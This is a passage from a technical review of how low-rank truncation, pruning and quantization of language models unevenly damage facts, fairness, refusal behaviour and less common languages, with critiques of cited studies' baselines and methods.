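Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, used the stricter control this question needs. The study truncated the model's internal vectors rather than its weights. For each prompt, Eliasof found the main patterns in how the vectors varied across token positions, kept only the strongest 25% or 50% of these patterns at one layer, and then ran the remaining layers.

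Eliasof compared each low-rank cut with three controls: a random projection, a projection that kept random token positions, and random noise. For each prompt and layer, he scaled every control to change the vectors by the same total amount as the cut. The experiment used Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three multiple-choice tests, with 200 prompts per combination.

Keeping only the strongest 25% of patterns lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. But in 10 of 12 combinations of model, test and rank, at least one control change of the same size harmed behaviour as much as truncation did, or more. The drop in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the discarded patterns held something the model needed.

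The results were clearer in the model's last layer, where Eliasof measured how strongly the vectors for different answer options varied together, relative to the variation within each option. Low-rank cuts disrupted this pattern more than either random projection did, but not more than random noise. A cut can therefore have a distinctive effect inside the model that doesn't show up in the answers.

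The same study gives another reason not to treat a low effective rank as damage in itself. In all 14 intact models that Eliasof examined, the effective rank of a multiple-choice prompt fell to a minimum in the middle layers and then rose again. In three models tested at nine depths, the ability to pick the right answer peaked well after this minimum. The prompt's vectors can evidently use few directions in the middle layers without losing the distinctions the model needs later. Eliasof calculates effective rank somewhat differently from Kalvakolanu, but the same caution applies to both measures.

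Despite these results, directions can matter. Weilun Xu found that changes along the weakest directions of the unembedding matrix did several times more harm than random changes of the same length. Directions in that matrix determine the final scores immediately, while Eliasof's cuts affected token patterns that many later layers could still process. To tell whether truncating a matrix inside a layer harms a concept because of the directions removed, researchers would need to compare truncation with random errors that change the matrix's output by the same amount.

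### Why larger models may repair less damage

Later layers can also hide damage by partly compensating for it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studied this with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", which the model has to retrieve from earlier in the sentence. The attention part of each layer is made up of parallel units called attention heads. A small share of the model's heads retrieve the right name and raise its score, while other heads partly suppress it.

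When the retrieval heads are damaged, the suppressing heads may reduce the name's score by less, and other parts of the model may add more to it. Gupta and colleagues found that crude 4-bit quantization of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M reduced those heads' contribution to the score by 1.70 points, but the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 0.54. The rest of the model made up about two thirds of the loss.

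Larger models compensated for less of the loss. When Gupta and colleagues switched off enough retrieval heads to remove 0.5 points from the right name's lead, Pythia-410M compensated fully, while about 0.38 points of the loss remained in Pythia-12B. One reason is that the smaller model's suppressing heads normally lowered the lead by about 1.1 points, compared with 0.2 in the larger one, so easing that suppression could restore more of the lead.

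They then repeated the comparison with better 4-bit quantization of the retrieval heads:

| Model | Share of the lost contribution that reached the output |
|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 55% |
| Pythia-12B | 91% |
| OPT-125M | 41% |
| OPT-6.7B | 98% |

OPT is an older family of open models from Meta. In each family, the share was much higher in the largest model than in the smallest, though it did not rise with every increase in size.

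Pruning gave a less consistent result. Gupta and colleagues switched off half of the heads eligible for pruning, either at random or in patterns that included as many of the ten strongest retrieval heads as possible. Compensation declined with model size under the targeted patterns, but stayed around zero with no steady trend under random pruning, perhaps because pruning had also removed heads that could have helped compensate.

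This can be consistent with the finding by Singh and colleagues that larger quantized models kept more definitions of rare words. Gupta and colleagues compared models after similar damage to their retrieval heads, and ordinary quantization may damage a larger model's heads less. In two of the six Pythia models, the better quantization never lowered the answer margin by as much as 0.5 points, however many retrieval heads it covered. The right name normally led by about 4 points, so most of these losses would not have changed the answer.

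The study did not use SVD. It also left the suppressing heads undamaged, whereas compressing a whole model would affect them too. Its most useful finding for truncation is that a small loss at the output can hide a much larger loss in the matrices that support an ability.

### From a sensitive matrix to a lost concept

A map of sensitive matrices can explain why a model fails, but it explains uneven losses only if concepts depend on different matrices. As a rough approximation, write the harm to a concept c as

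$$H(c) \approx \sum_M d_M\, w_M(c)$$

where d_M is the damage to matrix M and w_M(c) is how much the concept depends on that matrix. If every concept depended on the matrices in the same proportions, moving the damage from one matrix to another would change the total harm but not which concepts suffered most.

Perplexity averages this dependence over all the text, so it can miss a matrix that matters to only a few concepts. Suppose every concept depends on matrix A with a weight of 10. Most depend on matrix B with a weight of 1, but one rare concept, which affects 1% of tokens, depends on B with a weight of 8. B's average weight is only 1.07, so A looks more than nine times as sensitive. An engineer who relied on these averages would protect A and truncate B more.

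| Damage to A and B | Harm to common concepts | Harm to the rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 and 0.6 | 1.6 | 5.8 |

The new allocation halves the harm to common concepts but slightly increases the harm to the rare one. Choosing ranks by perplexity could therefore reduce the average harm while making it more uneven across concepts.

Some evidence suggests that different abilities depend on different parts of a transformer. In work by Gupta and colleagues, retrieval relied on identifiable attention heads, and they cite research that traced losses of factual recall under quantization to particular neurons and layers. The single truncation that most improved GPT-J was in the last layer for factual questions but in a middle layer for guessing gender. When Wang and Bagci removed several consecutive layers near the end of a model, the order in which it failed at tasks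 also changed.

Removing layers from one part of a model can give better perplexity but lower task accuracy than removing them from another. Basu and colleagues removed four of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B in two ways. Removing three layers near the middle and one near the end gave a perplexity of 8.63 and an average accuracy of 65.1% on four tests. Removing four later layers gave a slightly worse perplexity of 8.77 but a higher accuracy of 68.2%. Each test had only 300 questions, so some of the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

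The location of the damage probably matters less when compression affects the whole model. Wang and Bagci found that the order of task losses was nearly the same for different kinds of damage, as long as it was spread across the layers. Location could still matter for individual facts, but an average over a task would hide that effect.

Researchers could test whether the location of truncation affects which facts are lost by truncating one matrix at a time and recording the answer margin, rather than perplexity, for each of several thousand facts. If the same matrices were the most sensitive for nearly every fact, location would explain little about which facts are lost. If the most sensitive matrices differed between facts, and the sum of the separate effects predicted which facts fail when all the matrices are truncated together, location would be a cause of the uneven loss.

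## Do fairness, safety training and smaller languages suffer more than average ability?

Fairness between groups, the refusal of harmful requests and less common languages each affect few tokens in the English text that researchers usually test on. Compression could therefore damage them badly while perplexity hardly changes. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) measured fairness and several related behaviours in low-rank models. Most of the other evidence comes from pruning and quantization.

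### Trustworthiness after low-rank compression

Asante and colleagues compressed the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 with plain SVD and two other low-rank methods, FWSVD and BASEL. They used the base version, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. They decided how much to cut by choosing what share of the sum of the singular values to keep. For example, if the singular values are 10, 5, 2 and 1, keeping the first two retains 15 out of a total of 18, or 83%.

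| Test | 7B, uncompressed | 13B, uncompressed | 13B, SVD keeping 70% | 13B, SVD keeping 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses recovered from training text | 1.50% | 3.99% | 0.11% | 0.02% |
| Private details disclosed | 0% | 5.7% | 47.3% | 56.6% |
| Accuracy lost under attack, sentiment | 0.1 points | 18.8 points | 17.3 points | 19.6 points |
| Accuracy lost under attack, duplicate questions | 9.9 points | 37.5 points | 16.4 points | 9.9 points |
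| Moral judgements, no examples | 51.2% | 52.9% | 41.9% | 12.8% |
| Moral judgements, with examples | 54.6% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 56.7% |
| Gap between groups in predicted income | 0.17 points | 0.01 points | 2.00 points | 2.17 points |

In the first test, the model receives the 200 tokens before an email address in the Enron emails, a public collection common in training text. The score averages how often the model produces the full address, the username and the domain. In the second test, the prompt contains someone's private details, such as a phone number, and then asks for them. The attacks reword sentences in ways that mostly keep the meaning but tend to mislead models. In the moral judgement test, the model labels short scenarios as wrong or not wrong. In the last test, the model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and the score compares how often it predicts a high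 income for different groups.

Asante and colleagues conclude that low-rank compression makes models less likely to reproduce their training data and often more robust to attack, but weakens their ethics, fairness and protection of private details in a conversation. They attribute the protection of training data to lost capacity, since the fewer directions left in the weights can't hold enough detail to reproduce an exact address.

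They link robustness to the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. The lower the ratio, the less the matrix can magnify a small relative change in its input. Dropping the two weakest pieces in the example above lowers the ratio from 10 to 2, if we count only the pieces that remain.

To explain the losses, they cite research that found a direction in models' internal vectors that triggers refusals. If v is this direction and the u_i are the output directions of a matrix, truncation to rank r leaves the matrix unable to produce a part of v with squared length

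$$\sum_{i > r} (u_i \cdot v)^2$$

The formula is correct, but it applies to any direction that a matrix writes, including those for grammar or arithmetic. It would explain a greater loss of refusal than of other abilities only if the refusal direction lay further into the tail than others, and Asante and colleagues did not measure its position. For ethics, they suggest only that compression weakens alignment in general, and they offer no separate mechanism for fairness.

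### Could the compressed models simply be less capable?

The paper's explanation for the training-data result implies that the models became less capable. The SVD models refused only about 0.2% of the requests for email addresses, so compression had evidently erased the addresses rather than made the models better at withholding them. Low-rank compression can erase ordinary facts too. It removed most of another Llama 2 model's ability to answer open factual questions.

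The baseline for this test is also doubtful. The uncompressed model's 3.99% is the same score that Asante and colleagues report elsewhere for a version fine-tuned on mathematics, while the ordinary base model scored 1.91%. The SVD models recovered far less than either. But if the SVD models also had extra training, that training may have caused some of the changes in the other tests.

Asante and colleagues report only the drop in accuracy, not the accuracy on the original sentences, so the gain in robustness could come entirely from lower ability. For example, if a model can solve 90% of the items in a two-choice test and guesses on the rest, an attack that makes it fail on a quarter of the items it can solve lowers its accuracy from 95% to 72.5%. If a badly damaged model can solve only 4% and fails on the same fraction of them, its accuracy falls from 52% to 51%. The damaged model has a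 much smaller drop even though it is less accurate under attack.

For Qwen2.5-7B with SVD keeping 50%, the accuracy drop under attack shrank from 21.9 points to 0.015 on sentiment and from 63.4 points to 0.02 on duplicate questions. The same would happen if the model had stopped using the sentences. The uncompressed 7B Llama also lost less accuracy under attack than the 13B model, so a small drop can occur without compression.

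Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, found that robustness usually fell along with general ability. They compared the original models' scores with those of versions compressed by pruning, quantization or distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Truthfulness and ethics scores, like robustness, closely followed the share of general ability that the model kept.

The low scores on moral judgements probably reflect a problem with answering rather than with ethics. Guessing between two labels would score around 50%, and the uncompressed model did barely better than that without examples, so a compressed model with no moral sense should not fall to 12.8%. With examples in the prompt, the same compressed model scored 56.7%, and FWSVD keeping 70% reached 77.2%, well above the uncompressed model. Perhaps the compressed models rarely gave a usable answer without examples.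 Asante and colleagues state that they scored only definite answers, so in that case the lowest scores may rest on very few answers.

The fairness result has the opposite problem because its baseline is too good. High incomes are more common among men than women in these records, so even a perfect predictor would show a clear gap. The uncompressed model's gap was 0.01 points, which suggests that it gave nearly everyone the same prediction. The rise to about 2 points may only mean that the compressed model's predictions were more varied.

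Lower ability does not easily explain the increase in disclosures of private details, because a model must be able to copy a phone number to disclose it. Lost refusals don't explain it either. Without examples in the prompt, the uncompressed model refused only 2.4% of the requests, so losing every refusal could add at most 2.4 points. When the prompt included examples of refusing, SVD keeping 70% barely changed the refusal rate, from 49.3% to 49.0%, but disclosures rose from 3.3% to 23.6%. The increase must have come mainly from requests that the original model had neither refused nor answered correctly. Compression, or training after it, evidently changed how the model replied to those requests.

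### Bias scores that hide opposite shifts

Changes in bias can also cancel out and leave a single fairness score unchanged. Wu and colleagues looked for such changes in pruned and quantized models using WinoBias, a set of sentences that link "he" or "she" to one of 40 occupations. They scored each model by the percentage of sentence pairs in which it preferred the stereotypical version, so 50% means no overall preference.

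In one case, SparseGPT removed two of every four weights from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model chose the stereotypical version for "secretary" 71.9% of the time before pruning and 18.8% afterwards, a fall of 53.1 points. The score over all occupations fell by only 2.2 points. If the 40 occupations were equally common in the test, a fall of 53.1 points in one of them would lower the overall score by 1.3 points.

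The score went from 21.9 points above 50% to 31.2 points below it, so the lower score is not fairer. Random damage would tend to pull every occupation's score towards 50%, so it can't easily explain a score that goes so far past 50%.

Still, this is an extreme case. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 32 sentences, with 23 stereotypical choices before pruning and 6 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the change is −77.7 to −14.1 points. Wu and colleagues picked this case as one of the largest shifts among many occupations and compression settings, and they caution that stronger claims would need to account for this selection. The pruning was also severe, raising perplexity from 7.1 to 43.4.

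Opposite shifts also appeared under milder compression. Quantizing the same model to three bits with OmniQuant raised perplexity only to 9.5. The score rose by about 6 points for sentences with male pronouns and fell by about 4 for those with female pronouns, while the total score barely changed.

BBQ tests for stereotypes about age, disability, nationality and other traits. The total across all groups rose or fell by no more than about 5 points. The largest shift in any one group was for Down's syndrome, where stereotypical answers rose from 37.5% to 75% when Wu and colleagues removed 10% of the layers of Qwen3-8B, while the total fell by 1.2 points. But the confidence interval for the group's change runs from −17.3 to +74.4 points, so the change could be due to chance. No comparable group-by-group test of SVD seems to exist.

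### Refusal after pruning and quantization

Average ability also poorly predicts whether safety training survives. Von Rad and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.04 between the general ability a model kept and its safety score across 17 combinations of model and compression method. The correlations for fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not significant, but 17 cases are too few to rule out a moderate link.

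| Model and compression | Knowledge kept | Reasoning kept | Safety score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda, 50% | 84% | 40% | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ, 4 bits | 100% | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda, 50% | 90% | 79% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ, 4 bits | 99% | 99% | 87% |

Safety training was therefore sometimes more fragile than knowledge and sometimes less. The safety score averages performance on refusing harmful requests, resisting prompts designed to get around safety training, and answering harmless requests that sound harmful. A model that refuses fewer requests of every kind could do worse on the first two and better on the third.

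A model may give no harmful answer because it has refused or because it has produced nonsense, and *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates the two in models that handle both images and text. Pruning with Wanda weakened refusal, with an abrupt change somewhere between 30% and 50% of the weights removed. Quantization to four bits preserved genuine refusals better, and only 1.9% of outputs were incoherent. Refusal did not seem to depend on a few parts of the model, because damaging the parts that had seemed most important did no more harm than damaging random ones.

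Behaviour added late in training might depend on weak directions because late training usually changes the weights only slightly. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 10, 5, 2 and 1, and safety training adds a change of strength 0.5. If the change uses input and output directions that the matrix did not already use, it forms a fifth piece, which truncation removes first because it is the weakest. If the change instead adds a new output direction, u₅, to the strongest input direction, the output of the strongest piece goes from 10u₁ to 10u₁ + 0.5u₅, and its singular value rises to about 10.01. Truncation would then keep the whole change, although it is just as small.

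*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) gives some support to the first possibility. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on safety examples changed its weights along directions that barely overlapped with the original ones. However, the training used LoRA, which limits the change to a chosen number of directions, so the result is weak evidence of how many directions ordinary safety training needs. Little overlap is also expected by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions.

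The idea is therefore plausible but poorly supported. Fine-tuning made BERT more sensitive to the loss of its small singular values, but studies of newer models disagree about which singular values fine-tuning changes. Asante and colleagues' results on compressed Llama models can't settle the question, because the base version had no safety training to lose. A better test would be to remove the small singular values from a safety-trained model and compare how much it loses of its refusals and of older abilities that had similar answer margins.

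### Do smaller languages lose more?

Marchisio and colleagues (2024) found that quantization does more damage in languages that do not use the Latin script. Their study covered 23 languages and models of up to 103 billion weights. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) calls it the first in-depth study of quantized multilingual models.

Newer studies of pruning show that the gap between languages can be very large. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that removing half of Qwen3-8B's weights with Wanda lowered accuracy on open questions by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili. *M-Wanda* (2025), which covers 15 languages, also found that losses were worst in underrepresented languages and when pruning removed more than half of the weights.

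Other results are less clear. Von Rad and colleagues report that compression harms multilingual ability more than knowledge, but half of their multilingual score comes from BBQ, which is a test of social bias. Their separate scores for MMLU and for a multilingual version in 14 languages allow a closer comparison:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Share of English score kept | Share of multilingual score kept |
|---|---|---|
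| Wanda, 50% | 66% | 73% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 79% | 83% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 100% | 97% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 100% | 88% |

Quantization harmed the multilingual score more, while pruning harmed the English score more. Von Rad and colleagues also found no consistent extra loss in languages with little training data. The questions were multiple-choice, and compression often lowers scores less on these than on open-ended questions, so the test may miss losses like the one in Swahili.

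*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) found mostly similar damage across languages in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many alternative MLPs. Languages other than English did significantly worse in 9 of 40 comparisons, but 8 of these involved one task, writing descriptions of web domains. That task favored English because a common error was leaving the opening words untranslated.

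Compression may harm some languages more partly because the model learned less about them. Its associations in those languages would be weaker and its preferred answers would lead the alternatives by smaller margins, so the same damage would change more answers. Gurgurov, Gregor and colleagues (2025), in *On Multilingual Encoder Language Model Compression for Low-Resource Languages*, found smaller losses in languages for which the original model had more training data. However, they combined distillation and pruning, and tested only three languages.

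Another possible cause is calibration text that is mostly English. Suppose whitened truncation can keep only one of two pieces. The first adds 50 to the squared output on each Swahili token, the second adds 1 on each English token, and neither adds anything on the other language. Truncation keeps the Swahili piece only if more than about 2% of the calibration tokens are Swahili. If the model has learned Swahili less well, so that the Swahili piece adds only 5, the share must exceed about 17%. Poor training and English calibration text can therefore make each other's effects worse. Researchers may not notice, because many also test in English. Lavrinovics and colleagues, for example, calibrated their SVD method on 32 passages from English Wikipedia and focused their tests on English.

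Changing the calibration text while keeping the model fixed separates the two causes. *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) did this for a method that removes whole layers. Late layers appeared less important with English calibration text than with Hindi, Marathi or Tamil text. In two of three models, an equal mixture of English, Hindi and Marathi avoided some harmful choices of which layers to remove, and it also helped with Tamil, which was not in the mixture. In *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026), the effect on quantization was small. The average perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B over ten languages was 14.88 with English calibration text and 14.64 with multilingual text, a difference of 1.6%.

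For low-rank compression, the closest evidence comes from Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Compression via the Nested Activation-Aware Decomposition*. They use calibration text to choose most of the directions to keep, then use the remaining rank to approximate the rest of the weights as closely as possible, regardless of the calibration text. They report better results than plain or whitened truncation, especially at cuts of 30% to 50% and in multilingual settings. The methods compress the same model, so a lack of training data can't explain the difference between their results. At least part of the multilingual loss under whitened truncation seems to come from fitting the cut too closely to the calibration text.

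## Can a compression method be made to spare chosen concepts?

Truncation keeps whatever matters most under its objective, so a different objective should preserve different concepts. Newer methods minimize the error in each matrix's output rather than in its weights, or estimate how the output error will affect the model's predictions. Average scores have improved greatly as a result, but the papers that introduce these methods seldom examine the effect on particular concepts.

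### From errors in the weights to errors in the output

Let W′ be the compressed copy of a matrix W. Plain truncation minimizes the squared error in the weights, ‖W − W′‖². SVD-LLM, a method that many later ones build on, minimizes the squared error in the output on calibration text:

$$\lVert (W-W')X \rVert_F^2 = \lVert (W-W')S \rVert_F^2, \qquad SS^{\top} = XX^{\top}$$

SVD-LLM whitens the calibration inputs before truncating a weight matrix W. *Zero Sum SVD* (Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The method computes a matrix S from the calibration inputs X, where each column of X is the input that W receives for one token. It then truncates WS instead of W and multiplies the result by the inverse of S to undo the whitening. No other matrix of the same rank has a smaller output error on the calibration text. Plain truncation had made LLaMA-7B unusable at 80% of its size,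 but *Zero Sum SVD* reports a perplexity of 7.94 at that size with SVD-LLM.

SVD-LLM minimizes the total error over the calibration text, not the error on each concept. If every token belongs to one concept, the average error per token is

$$\frac{1}{T}\lVert (W-W')X \rVert_F^2 = \sum_c f_c\, e_c$$

where T is the number of tokens, f_c is the share of tokens that belong to concept c, and e_c is the average squared error on them. Suppose that removing one piece of a matrix causes a squared error of 25 on a rare concept, which accounts for 1 in 10,000 tokens. Removing another piece causes a squared error of only 0.05 on a common concept, which accounts for 1 in 10 tokens. The rare concept adds 0.0025 to the objective and the common one adds 0.005. A method that can keep only one piece will therefore sacrifice the rare concept, although the error there is 500 times as large each time the concept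 occurs.

The choice would reverse if the rare concept made up more than 2 in 10,000 tokens. An engineer could achieve this by adding calibration text about the concept, or by counting each of its tokens more than twice when computing XXᵀ. Engineers can therefore use calibration text to choose which concepts to spare, as long as they know in advance which ones need protecting.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the loss

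A large output error may hardly affect the model's predictions, while a small one may change them. Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Compression with Weighted Low-Rank Factorization*, addressed this before SVD-LLM appeared. Their method, Fisher-weighted SVD (FWSVD), starts from the objective

$$\sum_{i,j} I_{ij}\,(W_{ij}-W'_{ij})^2$$

I_ij is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weight W_ij, an estimate of the weight's Fisher information. It is large when a small change in the weight would change the loss a lot.

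No simple formula gives the best low-rank matrix when every weight has its own importance. Hsu and colleagues therefore give the same importance to all weights that multiply the same input coordinate. They can then minimize ‖(W − W′)D‖², where D is a diagonal matrix, by truncating WD and undoing the scaling. Unlike the whitening matrix S, D accounts for the loss, but it ignores how input coordinates vary together.

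Hsu and colleagues tested which singular values mattered in a BERT model trained to rate how similar two sentences are. They divided each matrix's singular values by size into ten equal groups, then removed one group at a time from all the layers.

| Group removed | Drop in score, plain SVD | Drop in score, FWSVD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 2.7% |
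| 9 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 (weakest) | 4.9% | 0.2% |

Under plain SVD, removing the weakest group did more harm than removing any of the seven groups ranked just above it. FWSVD almost eliminated this problem, even though it usually increased the error in the weights. The result fits the later finding by Staats, Thamm and Rosenow that BERT relies on its smallest singular values after fine-tuning.

Hsu and colleagues found a similar pattern on most of the eight tasks they tried, but they report only overall task scores. Their method lets an engineer choose which task to favour, because it uses gradients from that task's training data. They recommend it for models already trained on one task rather than for general models.

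### Fisher-Aligned Subspace Compression

Shihab and colleagues developed Fisher-Aligned Subspace Compression (FASC), the method that recovered about two thirds of Mistral-7B's loss on missing-fact questions. Their study is the most relevant of these to the loss of particular concepts because they also compared several kinds of fact.

FASC looks for a projection P that keeps k directions of a matrix's input x and deletes the rest. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to x, the deletion changes the loss by about −gᵀ(I − P)x. The stated aim is to minimize the average square of this change:

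$$J(P) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(g^{\top}(I-P)\,x\right)^2\right]$$

Under this objective, a direction can be important even if the inputs vary little along it. Inputs of 0.1 along a direction with a gradient of 20 change the loss by 2. Inputs of 10 along a direction with a gradient of 0.01 change it by only 0.1, although ranking by variance would put the second direction far above the first.

To choose the directions, Shihab and colleagues solve a different problem. They keep the directions v with the largest λ in

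$$\Sigma_{xg}\,\Sigma_{gg}\,\Sigma_{xg}^{\top}\,v = \lambda\,\Sigma_{xx}\,v$$

where Σ_xx, Σ_gg and Σ_xg are the averages of xxᵀ, ggᵀ and xgᵀ over the calibration text.

This equation doesn't follow from the first problem, though they present it as the solution. Doubling every gradient multiplies J by 4 and the left side of the equation by 16. More seriously, J squares each token's change in loss before averaging, while Σ_xg averages first, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose deleting a direction would raise the loss by 1 on half the tokens and lower it by 1 on the other half. J includes an average squared change of 1, but the direction's own entry in Σ_xg is zero, so FASC might discard it. The method may still choose useful directions in practice, but evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

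Shihab and colleagues cut Mistral-7B to half of its original rank, using 4,096 calibration samples from C4, a large collection of web text. They claim that FASC preserves 6 to 8 percentage points more accuracy than ranking by variance, with gains of 6.3 points on MMLU and 7.6 on LAMA, the missing-fact test. Across five other models, the gains on the two tests ranged from 4.7 to 7.7 points. When they kept 80% of Mistral's rank, the gain on LAMA was only 0.4 points.

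Shihab and colleagues also say that FASC lets a 7-billion-weight model match the factual recall of one with 13 billion. They base this on the compressed Mistral scoring almost as well as Llama 2 13B. This is weak evidence for the method, because Mistral scored higher than Llama 2 13B before compression, at 62.3% against 58.1% on MMLU. Halving the rank also doesn't necessarily halve the model's size.

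The scores for different kinds of fact on LAMA are more informative:

| Kind of fact | Original | Ranking by variance | FASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category of a thing | 92.5% | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| Dates of birth and death | 54.2% | 32.1% | 48.5% |
| Populations and distances | 52.8% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| Locations | 51.3% | 40.2% | 48.9% |

Dates suffered most under the ranking by variance, and FASC recovered about three quarters of that loss. (The paper's text reports losses of 18.2 points for dates and 15.8 for numbers, but these scores imply 22.1 and 17.0.) Shihab and colleagues suggest that precise dates and numbers depend on fine patterns in low-variance directions. Answer margins could also explain the order of the losses. A birth year competes with many similar years, while "a sparrow is a bird" has few close rivals, so almost any damage might affect dates first. Applying random errors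 of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

These categories are also broad. The score for dates could improve even if the model recovered the birth years of famous people and not those of obscure ones.

Shihab and colleagues conclude that ranking by variance preserves grammar and discards facts. On BLiMP, where the model must prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair, accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 82.3%. After correcting for guessing, the model kept 94% of its ability on BLiMP and 79% on LAMA, assuming that guessing scores almost nothing on LAMA. Part of this gap probably comes from the tests' formats, since Wang and Bagci found that damage reduces a model's ability to choose among candidates less than its ability to produce an answer.

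### What the FASC diagnostic measures

FASC takes longer to compute than an ordinary SVD, so Shihab and colleagues use a score called ρ to decide which layers need it:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \Sigma_{xg} \rVert_F}{\sqrt{\lVert \Sigma_{xx} \rVert_F\,\lVert \Sigma_{gg} \rVert_F}}$$

ρ works like a correlation between a layer's inputs and the gradients of the loss with respect to them. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and can't exceed 1. The FASC paper recommends the method for layers where ρ is above 0.3, which was true of 12 of Mistral's 32 layers. Using FASC on only those layers took just over a third as long as using it on all of them, and the model scored 56.9% on MMLU instead of 57.8%.

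Layers with a higher ρ tended to gain more from FASC, with a correlation of 0.73. In tests that kept 40% of the rank, LAMA accuracy rose from 35.8% to 48.9% for the 20% of layers with the highest ρ, but only from 51.2% to 51.5% for the 20% with the lowest. Exceptions included the first three layers, which had a high ρ but gained little, and the last layer, where compression did equal damage with either method.

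Shihab and colleagues call ρ a fundamental signal of stored knowledge, but a high ρ may indicate a layer where changing the weights would still improve predictions on the calibration text. If x affects the loss only through W, then Σ_xg, before the averages are subtracted, equals GᵀW, where G is the gradient of the average loss with respect to W. Training pushes G towards zero, and a layer where it remains large need not store many facts. Because ρ is one number per layer, it also can't identify which fact a cut would remove.

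Their experiment with false statements is similarly ambiguous. FASC chose much the same directions whether they calibrated it on web text, Wikipedia text or instructions, with overlaps above 85%, but the overlap fell below 60% when they used negated facts. They take this as confirmation that FASC finds directions that encode facts. But the model also assigns low probability to false statements, which changes the gradients, and true statements that were just as improbable might have had the same effect. The experiment does show that calibration text can strongly influence which directions survive.

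### Matching the logits, and changing the calibration text

Errors can also grow or shrink on their way to the output, so Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues (2026), in *Complete-SVD*, try to keep the compressed model's logits as close as possible to the original ones. They assume that the changes are small, and that the size of a matrix's inputs is unrelated to how strongly its outputs affect the logits. The objective for each matrix is then

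$$\lVert \Sigma_{\text{out}}^{1/2}\,(W-W')\,\Sigma_{\text{in}}^{1/2} \rVert_F^2$$

Σ_in is the average of xxᵀ, so it does the same job as whitening in SVD-LLM. Σ_out measures how strongly each output direction of the matrix affects the logits. Computing Σ_out exactly would require tens of millions of backward passes through Llama 2 7B for every calibration sequence. Kalle and colleagues estimate it with 64 passes, each using a random combination of the logits.

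They compressed Llama 2 7B to 80% of its size with and without each part:

| Information used | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|
| None (plain SVD) | 19,438 |
| Effect of outputs on the logits | 21.8 |
| Typical inputs | 8.5 |
| Both | 7.5 |
| Uncompressed model | 5.47 |

Knowing the typical inputs brought most of the improvement. This also means that Complete-SVD inherits the bias of calibration text against rare concepts.

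Unlike several related methods, it gives every logit the same weight. Successors to FWSVD instead weight each logit's change by either the token that came next or the probabilities the model predicted. To isolate the effect of this choice, Kalle and colleagues built KL-SVD, a version of their method that weights changes by predicted probability. They calibrated both versions on WikiText-2 and used them to compress Llama 3 8B to 70% of its size. Equal weights gave lower perplexity on news text from the Penn Treebank, at 123.7 compared with 172.7 for KL-SVD. KL-SVD did slightly better on WikiText-2 and on multiple-choice tests, where it averaged 45.6% compared with 44.2%.

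Equal weights may transfer better because KL-SVD gives almost no weight to a name that never gets much probability in the calibration text. Equal weights could therefore help with rare answers, but the results don't test that. Weilun Xu's consequence-ranked truncation of the unembedding matrix also weighted changes by probability, and it did much better than plain truncation, so neither weighting is best for every purpose.

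Changing the calibration text had a much larger effect than changing the weights on the logits. Kalle and colleagues repeated the same cut to Llama 3 8B with web text from C4:

| Calibration text | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 16.8 | 95.3 | 123.7 | 44.2% |
| C4 | 51.2 | 36.2 | 89.9 | 45.7% |
| Uncompressed model | 6.1 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 63.3% |

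The model stayed much better at predicting the kind of text that Kalle and colleagues used for calibration. Zhu and colleagues found the same with LLaMA-7B, which consistently performed worse when the test text differed from the calibration text. The gaps were largest after calibration on specialized text, such as mathematics problems. Yet average accuracy in the table changed by only 1.5 points, so standard test scores may reveal little about what the calibration text left out.

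These comparisons cover whole collections of text, which differ in style and vocabulary as well as facts. Researchers could find out which knowledge depends on calibration by choosing two sets of equally rare facts that the original model gets right, adding passages about only one set to the calibration text, and comparing how many facts in each set the compressed model still gets right. The test passages would have to be new, so that the result didn't depend on repeating the same wording.

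### Choosing ranks across the whole model

The objectives above determine which directions a matrix keeps, but not how many. Kalle and colleagues found that the number kept, called the rank, can matter more when compression is mild. For Llama 3 8B compressed to 90% of its size, choosing each layer's rank according to the layer's sensitivity lowered perplexity on C4 from 22.4 to 11.4, close to the uncompressed model's 9.5. With ranks chosen this way, the choice between KL-SVD and Complete-SVD made almost no difference.

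Abbasi and colleagues choose the ranks without compressing each matrix separately to measure its sensitivity. They whiten every matrix and estimate how the loss would change if they removed one of its pieces:

$$\Delta L_i \approx -\sigma_i\, u_i^{\top} H v_i, \qquad H = G\,(S^{-1})^{\top}$$

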